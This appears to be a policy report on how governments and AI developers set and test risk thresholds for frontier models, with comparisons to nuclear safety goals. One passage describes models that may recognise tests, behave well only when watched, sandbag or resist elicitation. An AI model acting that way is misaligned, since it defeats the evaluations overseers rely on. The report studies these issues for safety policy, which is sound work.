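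The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. They already work with the agencies concerned, have secure facilities and don't depend on AI developers for money. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. The centres' assessments could catch technical mistakes, but they would not tell the public what the threshold is or whether it is sensible.

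Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under freedom of information law and then sued, as Hale (2026) reported in *Federal agencies sued* on 3 September. Less than two weeks later, the government released 132 pages of records, nearly all of them redacted. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them beyond the names of two White House technology officials who took part in the discussions. Protect Democracy's lead counsel, Deana El-Mallawany, argues that secrecy makes corruption more likely, as well as mistakes that openness could prevent. She said in September that the suit would continue and that she expected an agreement soon on a schedule for further releases.

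There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. A model trained on a test can score well on it without having the ability it is meant to measure. Scale's Max Fenkell gave this reason for keeping DualChem's data out of public view. A developer with access to a test could also train a model to do badly on it, and a detailed account of which hacking tasks a model completed could help attackers choose a model. De Mooy accepts that pre-release security review is reasonable in principle and that some technical detail should stay classified.

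These arguments justify hiding the test questions and detailed results, but they are much weaker reasons to hide the threshold. An exam board can publish the syllabus and pass mark while keeping the questions secret. De Mooy cites export control as a precedent: for decades the government has published limits, such as the length of encryption keys, while keeping its assessment methods classified. The comparison is imperfect because key length is measured in bits, whereas hacking ability has no agreed unit. A public threshold for hacking ability would have to be partly verbal, and developers would argue about what the words meant, but they would at least know what the threshold said.

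### Developers' own thresholds

Developers test their models against capability thresholds in their own safety policies. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical. Anthropic's 2026 system cards, which it publishes with new models, use thresholds called CB-1 and CB-2 for chemical and biological weapons. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework has "critical capability levels", several of which concern how much a model could help attackers. The table summarizes each threshold and quotes part of its definition.

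| Threshold | Who gets the help | What the model makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High, cyber | Anyone running cyber operations | Automated attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or automated discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws |
| OpenAI Critical, cyber | Anyone, since the model needs little or no human help | Working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems "without human intervention", or novel attacks from a single high-level goal |
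| OpenAI High, biological and chemical | Novices with some relevant technical background | Creation of known biological or chemical threats |
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with "basic technical backgrounds" | Known chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic CB-2 | More capable groups | Novel chemical or biological weapons with still greater potential for damage |
| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift | Attackers in general | Enough help with major cyberattacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
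| Google DeepMind, weapons uplift | Actors with low to medium resources | The same kind of additional harm, through weapons of mass destruction |

OpenAI's biological High threshold and Anthropic's CB-1 both cover a model that helps someone with modest training make a weapon that already exists. But OpenAI measures the model's help against the tools available in 2021, so a new model can cross the threshold even if it adds nothing to what other chatbots offer today. A company that used today's tools as its baseline could get the same results from the same model and conclude that the model had not crossed the threshold.

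Google DeepMind's wording refers to "expected harm", which combines the probability of an attack with its severity. The company therefore needs a risk model, including some estimate of how many people would attempt an attack. This is closer to a risk threshold than OpenAI's two cyber levels, which describe abilities. However, "severe scale" is not a number, so the wording alone does not determine when the threshold is crossed.

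Companies differ in which risks they set thresholds for. Anthropic's system cards for its 2025 models noted that its policy set no formal capability threshold for cyber operations, although the company tested for them.

Suppose a new model can break into the networks of moderately well-defended companies by itself but fails against the best-defended targets. It would count as High, and probably not Critical, under OpenAI's definitions. Its classification under Google DeepMind's definitions would depend on how much additional harm the company expects from attackers who use it. It would not have crossed any formal threshold in Anthropic's 2025 policy. The NSA might or might not designate the model as covered, and only people with clearance would know why. In California, the developer would have to assess whether the model, acting without meaningful human oversight, could cause a disaster above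 the state's minimum for casualties or damage.

The White House accord that leading developers signed in September does not appear to close these gaps. Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026) reports that the accord names cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and unauthorised access to technical systems as areas that need safeguards. The article mentions no common threshold, so the accord's outside auditors may have little to check a developer against except the developer's own policy.

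### The Seoul commitments

The mismatch is partly deliberate. At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments had brokered. Each company promised to set thresholds at which severe risks from a model would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if the company could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

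The signatories could define their thresholds by model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the context of use. Two companies could therefore honour the same commitment with thresholds that nobody can compare. They were to take input from trusted actors, including their home governments "as appropriate", but no government had to agree to the thresholds.

Anthropic and OpenAI published their first policies of this kind in 2023, and Google DeepMind released its own a few days before the Seoul summit. The Seoul commitments spread the approach to other companies and gave it government approval. They also used the word that a national risk definition would need, "intolerable", but let the companies decide what it meant. This was defensible in 2024, when governments had little experience testing frontier models and the alternative was probably no thresholds at all.

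### The British approach

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests many of the same models, also with developers' voluntary cooperation. No statute lets it block a release or sets a pass mark, and it mainly reports what models can do. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that models completed apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. It also described the first model AISI had tested that could complete some tasks normally requiring more than ten years of experience.

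Figures like these show a trend that anyone can follow, and AISI does not have to decide what the country will tolerate, which few people would consider a technical institute's job. The drawback is that someone else has to decide whether 50% is too much, and no British law assigns that decision to anyone. The Associated Press compares American AI testing unfavourably with car safety, where the government crashes cars, publishes the data and then prescribes national standards. AISI runs a version of the crash tests and publishes a fair amount of what it learns, but no one in Britain prescribes the standard.

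AISI also has far more money than CAISI. The Associated Press estimates that CAISI's budget is about one-eighth the size of AISI's, which would put AISI's at around $80 million a year. The two bodies have run at least one joint testing exercise, which NIST lists among CAISI's publications. Such cooperation can bring their methods closer together even though neither has a pass mark.

### Missing definitions or immature measurement?

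Most of the differences between the written thresholds reflect choices about whom to worry about, what to compare a model with and how much damage counts, so better tests would not remove them. Even if every developer could measure a model's abilities perfectly, OpenAI would still compare its biological results with the tools of 2021, and Google DeepMind would still need to decide how much harm is "severe". A shared definition could settle these differences, at least for government testers, without any advance in the science.

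Testers who agreed on the definition could still reach different verdicts. They could accept the same limit on the risk of a chemical attack but disagree about what a DualChem score of 67% implies for a novice in a laboratory. HeadTopics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void* reports that the government also lacks a standard process for testing how safely AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, operate. The researcher Sayash Kapoor noted that earlier methods checked only the final outcome, such as whether an agent had booked a flight, and so missed errors along the way.

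NIST has begun work on measurement. CAISI sought public comment on draft best practices for automated benchmark tests (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*), and a platform NIST announced in July will grade models in selected areas on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Work on the definition is much less advanced. The Super Intelligence Force, a White House group that Trump announced in October, has 120 days to make recommendations, and its remit includes standards, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. The separate order that renamed the technology asks officials for a possible new federal definition of "Super Intelligence", but that would define the technology without settling which of its risks are unacceptable.

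Most of the inconsistency in the written thresholds probably comes from the lack of a shared definition. The causes of inconsistent verdicts on actual models are harder to judge because the government publishes so few verdicts, but measurement probably matters at least as much as the missing definition, especially for models close to a threshold. Agencies could still agree on a definition first, since they could then work out which measurements they need. For example, a tester who knows that the limit concerns novices making known chemical weapons can design a study with novices, while one told only to assess chemical risk may write another set of exam questions.

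## How does a risk definition become a test?

To turn a limit on risk into a test, analysts work backwards from the harm. They trace how a model could contribute to it, estimate how much help would make the harm too likely, and have testers check whether a model gives that much help. The arithmetic is easy, but several of the inputs are guesses, and changing one of them can change the answer a lot.

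### The derivation

Koessler and colleagues describe a procedure that uses the same risk model to derive a capability threshold and to identify the safeguards that would bring the risk back under the limit. An AI model that reaches the threshold may go ahead only with those safeguards.

Setting the risk threshold means choosing a number and specifying what it covers. A limit on one type of attack should be stricter than a limit on all attacks combined. US rocket launches, for example, once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast. Regulators later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which is roughly the sum of the earlier limits.

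A limit on harm within 12 months suits a company's business cycle but could miss harm from a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. The limit may also have to cover harm anywhere in the world, since AI companies sell their services globally.

A risk definition also needs a rule for deciding when a model has caused a harm. Lawyers ask whether a harm would have occurred "but for" the defendant's act, and the same test can be applied to a model. Koessler and colleagues think this test would include too many harms if used by itself, because a general-purpose model contributes a little to many events. They suggest counting only the direct effects of developing, deploying or using a model. This would include an attack by someone who used the model, but not the hardship of workers who lost their jobs to it.

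### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a country tolerates an added risk of 1 in 10,000 a year that a frontier model leads to a biological attack killing at least 1,000 people. Analysts estimate that groups around the world make 20 serious attempts a year, and that each attempt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without the model. The risk without the model is then about 20 × 0.00001 = 0.0002 a year, or 2 in 10,000.

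The uplift factor, u, is the number by which the model multiplies each attempt's chance of success. If every group uses the model, the yearly risk rises to 0.0002 × u, and the added risk is 0.0002 × (u − 1). The added risk reaches the tolerated 0.0001 when u is 1.5, so the model may increase an attempt's chance of success by at most 50%.

A model with an uplift factor of 3 would add 0.0004, four times the limit. Its safeguards would have to cut that added risk by at least 75%. This is harder than blocking 75% of dangerous requests, because an attacker can rephrase a blocked request. If a filter catches three in four requests and an attacker tries ten versions, at least one gets through about 94% of the time, assuming each try is independent.

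The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Yearly risk without the model | Highest tolerable u | Help that safeguards must stop if u = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 2 in 10,000 | 1.5 | 75% |
| Each attempt is ten times likelier to succeed | 20 in 10,000 | 1.05 | 97.5% |
| Each attempt is ten times less likely to succeed | 0.2 in 10,000 | 6 | None |
| 10 attempts a year, not 20 | 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 50% |
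| Tolerated added risk of 1 in a million | 2 in 10,000 | 1.005 | 99.75% |

The chance that a given terrorist group could carry out a biological attack is not known to within a factor of ten, and probably not to within a factor of a hundred. A tenfold change in that estimate, up or down, decides whether a model with an uplift of 3 needs near-perfect safeguards or none. Two agencies could apply the same national definition to the same test results and reach opposite verdicts because they had different estimates of what attackers can do without the model. A national definition would therefore need to come with an agreed set of baseline estimates.

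The tolerance in the last row is plausible. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. The strictest limit is a Swiss one for fixed installations and tunnels. Britain's limit for transporting dangerous substances is far looser, but even under that limit, 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable. The comparison is rough because these limits apply to particular activities, not to the risk that a model adds to the world. Still, a country that copied even the most lenient of the acceptable levels would have to detect an uplift of half a percent, which no experiment could do.

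The example also leaves out some ways a model can add risk. A model would use up the whole tolerance if it led 10 more groups to try without changing each attempt's chance of success, or if it raised the number of attempts from 20 to 25 and multiplied each attempt's chance of success by 1.2. A laboratory study can help estimate an attacker's chance of success but provides almost no evidence about how many people will try.

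### Added to what?

The example counts only the risk the model adds compared with a world without it. Koessler and colleagues prefer this marginal risk to total risk where AI worsens an existing danger. They insist on expressing the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. But they point out that nobody has settled what the baseline should be. It could be a world without AI, a world with competitors' current models, or one that also includes the company's own earlier models.

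Developers have since chosen different baselines. Ziosi and colleagues list human performance, earlier states of the world, a company's previous model and rivals' models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial of whether an early version of the Beam model gave novices more help than Kimi K3, an existing model, in planning how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Because the trial had few participants and one significant outlier, the developers concluded only that neither model offers material uplift. A trial that only compares one model with another can't establish even that, because showing whether either one helps requires a group without any model.

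A baseline that moves with the market lets risk build up unnoticed. Suppose five developers in turn each release a model that adds exactly 1 in 10,000 to the existing yearly risk. Every model passes, but the yearly risk rises from 2 in 10,000 to 7 in 10,000. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. They compare marginal risk with a European transport principle under which a new system must be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. That principle works better for trains, because a new train usually replaces an old one, while a new AI model usually joins the models already in use.

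Expected competition makes this worse. Koessler and colleagues warn that if developers are allowed to count the models their rivals are about to release, each can behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

A fixed baseline, such as OpenAI's 2021 baseline, prevents this drift, but can block the release of a model that adds nothing to what attackers already have. In the University of California, Berkeley report *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Raman, Madkour and colleagues see some value in comparing a new model with existing ones, but not as the only comparison. They distinguish models that a company runs on its own servers, which it can withdraw, from models with openly released weights, which nobody can effectively recall. They consider it bad policy to justify each open release by comparing it with the last one.

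The most workable national definition would probably limit both the total risk from all frontier models, relative to a fixed baseline year, and the risk that any one model may add. Regulators could then approve a model that adds no new risk, and use the cap on total risk to detect when many small additions had become a large one.

### Novices in a laboratory

Scientists can come closer to measuring the uplift factor than any other part of the calculation. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report what they describe as the largest and longest randomised trial of uplift in a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic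 sequence. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a stand-in virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, but because so few people succeeded, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters and with AI more than doubling it.

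Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. The estimated uplift on a typical task was 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The two upper limits match by coincidence.) Other results also suggested modest help. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages tracked, and they successfully grew cells about six days sooner. But both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model.

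The 1.42 is the uplift on one task, while the limit of 1.5 in the invented example applies to a whole attack, so the 1.42 does not show that the models pass. When every step of an attack is necessary, the chance of success is the product of the chances at each step, given success at the earlier steps, so the uplifts multiply too. Five steps with an uplift of 1.42 each would give an overall uplift of about 5.8. To keep the overall uplift below 1.5, the average uplift per step would have to stay below about 1.08.

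Multiplying the uplift at each step could also exaggerate the overall uplift. More than half of the people without AI succeeded at growing cells, so no amount of help could have doubled the success rate at that step. People who get through one difficult stage may also need the least help with the next. The trial showed no sign of compounding over the three core tasks, for which the statistical model estimated an uplift of 1.32, but the trial was too small to rule compounding out. It also omitted much of what an attacker would have to do. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and did not ask anyone to join the steps into a complete project.

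Even if 1.5 were a limit for single tasks, the trial could not show whether the models exceed it, because 1.5 lies well inside the interval. A rough calculation from the published interval gives about a 40% chance that the true figure is higher than 1.5. Raman and colleagues describe two rules a tester might use. The first passes a model if the average estimate is below the threshold, so these models would pass at 1.42. The second requires the upper end of the interval to be below the threshold, so they would fail at 2.62. The choice of rule determines who bears the risk when results are uncertain, and a national definition that didn't specify the rule would leave much of what it was meant to decide unresolved.

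Raman and colleagues recommend a larger study when the interval overlaps the threshold, which is sound advice but expensive here. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but the actual rates were so low that their study had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. By a standard formula, reliably distinguishing a 6.6% success rate from one 1.5 times as high would take roughly 1,000 people in each group. The models tested would also be out of date by the time such a study finished, since OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models during the eight weeks of Hong and colleagues' study.

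Uplift also depends on the type of task. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave novices up to 13 hours with several models on biology problems they could solve at a computer, and found substantial uplift. The two results are compatible, because AI may be much better at supplying knowledge than at teaching people to handle cells. If so, the same model would exceed a threshold on a test of planning and fall below it on a test of laboratory work.

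### What tests miss

Test results can also be wrong in ways that a larger sample would not fix. Testers may fail to bring out everything a model can do, which researchers call under-elicitation. According to Ziosi and colleagues, tests may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than later users will. Results can also depend on how well people use the model. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the participants with AI never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. A determined attacker might well get more out of the same system, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating the trial's results as a worst case.

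Measured uplift is therefore closer to a lower bound than to a neutral estimate. If a test finds an uplift of 1.4 and better tools later increase it by a fifth, uplift rises to about 1.7 and the model crosses the hypothetical limit without retraining. The usual remedy is a safety margin. The EU's Code of Practice requires one that accounts for under-elicitation, later improvements in ability and safeguards that fail, but Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave it out. For openly released models, Raman and colleagues suggest setting the threshold as low as halfway to the level of a human expert, but this is a rule of thumb that nobody has derived from a measured error rate.

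A model that recognises a test might behave well only while it is being tested, or deliberately perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Raman and colleagues want testers to check for this, and note that an advanced system might also resist the extra training that testers use to draw out hidden abilities. Ordinary measurement errors tend to cancel out over many trials, but these behaviours always make the model look safer, so repeating the test would only make testers more confident in the wrong answer.

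Another weakness of benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, is that they become "saturated" once models solve every problem. Evaluators can then no longer use the scores to tell a dangerous model from a more dangerous one, so a capability threshold tied to a benchmark score stops working when it matters most. Hong and colleagues also point out that experts write many biology benchmarks in technical language, so a high score may show how useful a model is to an expert, who can spot its mistakes, rather than to a novice.

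Testing the safeguards is no easier. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on released models from seven developers. For this reason, Raman and colleagues would set some thresholds as if a model had no safeguards. This is cautious, but it removes the last step of the derivation, in which better safeguards allow a more capable model to go ahead.

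### Risks with no base rate

The calculation works for terrorism because people were trying to make biological weapons before AI existed. Loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human control and nobody can stop it, has no comparable history. The risk without AI is zero, so an uplift factor has nothing to multiply. A government can still set a limit of a 1 in 10,000 chance a year, but testers cannot convert that limit into a score.

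Ziosi and colleagues say that a lack of historical data makes this risk hard to estimate, and that the usual substitute, structured questioning of experts, is underexplored for frontier AI. A threshold for loss of control therefore has to rest on judgment about warning signs. Raman and colleagues argue, for example, that if self-replication is unacceptable in any model, the threshold should be set several levels of ability below it.

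Some researchers would ask the developer for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the chance of catastrophe is acceptably low. Ziosi and colleagues doubt whether this approach suits a technology that changes so fast. Safety cases come from mature engineering fields and cannot rule out dangers that nobody has thought of, so they may create false confidence.

A national definition should probably treat attacks and loss of control differently. It could set a numerical tolerance for attacks and list forbidden abilities or behaviours for loss of control, because only attacks have any data to support a number.

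### Putting numbers on cyberattacks

Cybercrime is a better place to try the full calculation because there are many attacks every year and records of what they cost. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents models of nine kinds of attack, including ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses. Each model calculates the expected economic damage per year by multiplying four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does.

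The researchers first used threat reports and past cases to estimate these factors for a world with little or no AI. They then chose two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, to link the factors to something testers can measure. For the ransomware model, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how each factor would change if an AI system could solve a benchmark problem of a given difficulty, then discussed and revised their estimates. A Monte Carlo simulation combined thousands of random values drawn from the experts' ranges to produce a spread of possible damage.

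In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of late 2025 increased the estimated risk. The estimates were significantly higher still for AI that solves every problem in the benchmarks. No single factor explained the increase. AI seemed to help attackers launch more attacks as well as better ones, which supports the worry that tests of individual success miss part of the risk.

The estimates are uncertain, however. The ransomware model alone required 50 estimates with ranges from each expert, so the researchers prompted a language model to play five different experts and produce estimates at scale. In the ransomware scenario, where they could compare the two, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were often lower, by as much as 70%. The resulting estimates of the total increase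 in risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. One human expert gave a figure for AI-assisted attackers that was a third of the figure without AI, apparently because they overlooked the baseline.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but their risk model is still useful. It shows a regulator where experts disagree, which asking them whether an AI model is dangerous would not. The experts roughly agree on an attacker's chances of success but disagree widely about how many attackers there will be, so the regulator can collect data on the number of attackers. The method also shows how a benchmark score could feed into a risk threshold, a link that is mostly left to intuition with capability thresholds.

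Test designers have less to draw on in biology. In *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring*, Kim and Potluri (2025) propose a score for AI-assisted biological attacks that is meant to resemble the expected number of casualties per incident. They divide an attack into research, procurement, building and deployment. Even a perfect score of this kind would not fit every definition of unacceptable risk. A certain loss of 100 lives and a 10% chance of losing 1,000 have the same expected number of deaths, but only the second could breach a limit on attacks that kill at least 1,000.

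### How much weight the estimate can bear

The main argument for setting a risk threshold, even with inputs this uncertain, comes from Koessler and colleagues, who say it keeps attention on harm to society. A capability threshold can target a harmless ability, and nobody will notice the mistake unless someone has tried to work out how that ability could lead to harm. A risk threshold also makes it harder to commission a risk estimate and then ignore it. It can last longer than a list of required safeguards, because developers remain free to find cheaper or better ways of meeting it. The drawback is that regulators need enough expertise to check each developer's reasoning, and may have to produce their own estimates.

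The main argument against basing tests on a risk definition is that the risk is hard to estimate. There have been few incidents, the worst outcomes are rare, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies and governments. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have the intelligence on who might attack and where society is vulnerable. A joint risk model would help, but each side has reasons to withhold its information.

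Another objection is that AI is like electricity, a general-purpose technology whose maker cannot foresee or answer for every use. Koessler and colleagues reply that the law routinely decides which consequences a person is responsible for. To counter developers' incentive to produce low estimates, they suggest assigning each stage of an attack to a different assessor, so that no assessor sees how an answer affects the final verdict. They answer the objection that people will never agree on the value of a life or the claims of future generations by arguing that companies already make these choices implicitly whenever they release a model.

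Koessler and colleagues want risk estimates to inform decisions but not determine them. They would therefore let a company keep a capability threshold that is too lax according to its risk model, if the capability has large benefits or the company has good reason to distrust the estimate. This flexibility is realistic, but it also creates an obvious loophole, since a developer can nearly always find some reason to distrust an estimate it dislikes.

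Raman and colleagues are less flexible. They accept weighing risks against benefits at lower levels of danger, but see no benefit that could justify an intolerable risk. They argue for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety. A model crosses their threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it is "substantially more useful" than baseline sources such as scientific literature and technical manuals. The threshold is cautious, and a regulator could adopt it now. But they define "substantial" only as greater than detectable, so two testers could easily disagree about whether an uplift of 1.4 is substantial.

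Koessler and colleagues suggest partly closing the loophole by attaching a fixed procedure to the threshold, but not a fixed verdict. A developer whose model crosses the threshold could be required to run further tests with outside evaluators, or to notify its board or a regulator, which might have the power to veto the release. In the invented example, the model has an estimated uplift of 1.4 for a whole attack, with an upper bound of 2.6. The developer would have to show the regulator its estimate, and the regulator could demand stronger safeguards while the further tests ran, but the model would not be automatically approved or banned.

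## How have numerical safety goals worked in nuclear power and aviation?

Regulators in nuclear power and aviation have set numerical limits on the probability of rare disasters for decades, even though nobody could check the estimated probabilities directly. These limits have shaped many decisions, although the best-known American nuclear figures were never legally binding. Engineers calculated the estimates from the failure rates of ordinary parts such as pumps and sensors. Nobody has a comparable method for frontier AI.

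### The 1986 nuclear safety goals

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required "adequate protection" of the public from nuclear power, and Congress left regulators to decide what that meant. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) says it does not mean "the elimination of all risk". At first, regulators could not estimate how likely a serious accident was. They required plants to withstand a few hypothetical accidents under pessimistic assumptions.

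In probabilistic risk assessment, analysts estimate a nuclear plant's accident risk by adding up the chances of many sequences of failures that could lead to an accident. Suppose a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, and the reactor then needs at least one of two pumps, each of which fails to start once in 100 tries. If the pumps fail independently, the yearly chance of an accident from this sequence is 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100, or 1 in 10 million. If both pumps also share a power supply that fails once in 1,000 tries, the chance rises to about 11 in 10 million.

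The first full assessment was the *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400) of 1975. Guerra and Khlaaf, two safety engineers writing for the AI Now Institute, note that it relied on uncertain equipment data and overlooked causes such as earthquakes and ageing parts. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) moved away from the study in 1979.

In March of that year, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. In May, the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety recommended that the agency consider numerical goals. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published in 2025, says the committee knew that engineering judgment would often be the main or only basis for a decision, and wanted numbers as a yardstick for that judgment.

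The committee's 1980 trial version was more ambitious than anything the NRC later adopted. It set an upper limit and a lower goal for each risk. It gave extra weight to large accidents by raising the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2, so that 1,000 deaths in one accident counted as about 4,000. It also valued further improvements at up to $5 million for each early death averted.

The NRC's final policy statement, published in August 1986, has two qualitative goals. Nuclear plants should add no significant risk to any individual's life or health. Their risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of competing ways to generate electricity, and should not add significantly to other risks.

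Two "health objectives" put numbers on these goals. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. For people within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes. About 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year and about 2 in 1,000 died of cancer, so the objectives equal annual risks of about 5 in 10 million for prompt death and 2 in a million for fatal cancer.

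The NRC set the 0.1% by judgment rather than calculation. It considered the figure low enough that people near a plant would have no special reason to worry, and added that a higher figure would not necessarily mean a significant risk. Since nobody can measure a risk of 5 in 10 million directly, the NRC also needed working limits on events inside the plant.

| Level | Figure | What became of it |
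|---|---|---|
| Qualitative goals | None | Unchanged since 1986 |
| Health objectives | 5 in 10 million a year (prompt death), 2 in a million (cancer death) | Unchanged since 1986, as 0.1% of other risks |
| Large release of radioactive material | 1 in a million per reactor per year | Proposed in 1986; staff stopped trying to define "large" in 1993 |
| Core damage | 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year | Omitted in 1986; a benchmark since 1990 |
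| Large early release, before people nearby can evacuate | 1 in 100,000 per reactor per year | Proposed in 1997 as a replacement for the large-release figure |

The goals leave out some of the harms people fear most from nuclear power. The 1983 draft excluded sabotage and the theft of nuclear material because there was "no basis for measuring risk" from them. The goals also don't cover contaminated land, although NRC staff observed in 1997 that Chernobyl had shown how much it could matter. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the commissioners again declined to treat economic damage as equivalent to harm to health. A reactor could therefore meet every objective and still pose a serious risk of making a region uninhabitable, as long as people got out in time.

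### How the goals reached decisions

For several years the goals had little formal role. In 1990 the commissioners told staff to consider them when writing regulations but not to use the numbers as licensing standards, because the estimates were too uncertain, even though a sample of plants had done better than the health objectives required. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan's comparison of AI with four older industries, describes the core damage and large release figures as levels that American operators must demonstrate. This overstates their legal force. The NRC deliberately made them non-binding, which matters to anyone who cites them as a precedent for binding AI thresholds.

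Trying to define a "large release" took up much of this time. Staff first proposed defining it as any release that could kill someone outside the plant. They later found that any definition, combined with the limit of 1 in a million, would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives it was supposed to represent. The advisory committee pointed out that a definition would either replace the goals or be redundant. AI agencies would face the same problem when they translate a tolerated risk into a capability threshold, which can turn out far stricter or laxer than the risk limit without anyone intending it.

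In July 1998, the NRC published a general procedure for using the numbers in decisions about individual plants, 12 years after the policy statement and 19 years after the committee's first recommendation. The procedure is in NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (1998), known as Regulatory Guide 1.174, which deals with operators who want to change something about an existing plant.

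Suppose an operator wants to test an emergency pump less often, and its analysts estimate that this would raise the yearly chance of core damage by 3 in a million. Under NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), the current version of the guide, the agency will consider the change only if the plant's total yearly chance of core damage is reasonably shown to be below 1 in 10,000. The same condition applies to any increase of between 1 and 10 in a million. The agency will consider smaller increases without a calculation of the plant's total risk, and it normally won't consider larger ones. The limits for a large early release are ten times stricter.

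Meeting the numbers is only one of five principles. The change must also comply with existing rules (unless the operator is asking for an exemption), keep several layers of protection, preserve safety margins and be monitored. The guide describes its own boundaries as "indicative values only". Koessler and colleagues propose much the same role for AI risk thresholds.

The goals also help limit what the regulator can require. The NRC can make an existing plant go beyond adequate protection only if the change makes the plant substantially safer and is worth the cost. Staff use the core damage benchmark to screen these proposals, and a change that lowers the chance of core damage by at least 1 in 10,000 per year clearly counts as substantial. A company may accept a public risk limit more readily if it also limits the new requirements the regulator can impose.

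In its 1986 statement, the NRC chose to use the mean of an uncertain risk estimate. AI developers and testers still handle this choice in different ways. Using the mean is stricter than it sounds, because a small chance of a very high risk raises it. For example, if analysts think there is a 90% chance that a risk is 1 in a million and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 10,000, the mean is about 11 in a million.

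The American record is too short to show whether the calculated risks are accurate, because a fleet of 100 reactors that only just met the benchmark would suffer core damage about once a century. Worldwide, at least five power reactors have suffered core damage in roughly 20,000 reactor-years: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is a rate of about 2.5 in 10,000 a year, which is worse than the American benchmark. None of the five was subject to the benchmark at the time, but the comparison is a reason to suspect that calculated risks tend to be too low.

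### Should the goals be binding?

In *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2001), the NRC's top staff official wrote that the policy "was not a regulation" but had influenced several regulatory actions. He recommended updating it to include the working limits on core damage and early release. The commissioners rejected the update, and the 1986 text still stands.

The argument came up again with Part 53, the new licensing rules for advanced reactors. NRC staff wanted to write the health objectives into the rule, but in 2024 the commissioners told them to take the objectives out. According to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*, some parties found earlier drafts too rigid or even unusable, and NRC officials listed the treatment of health objectives among the changes in the final version. The rule took effect on 29 April 2026 and is optional, as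 Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* explains.

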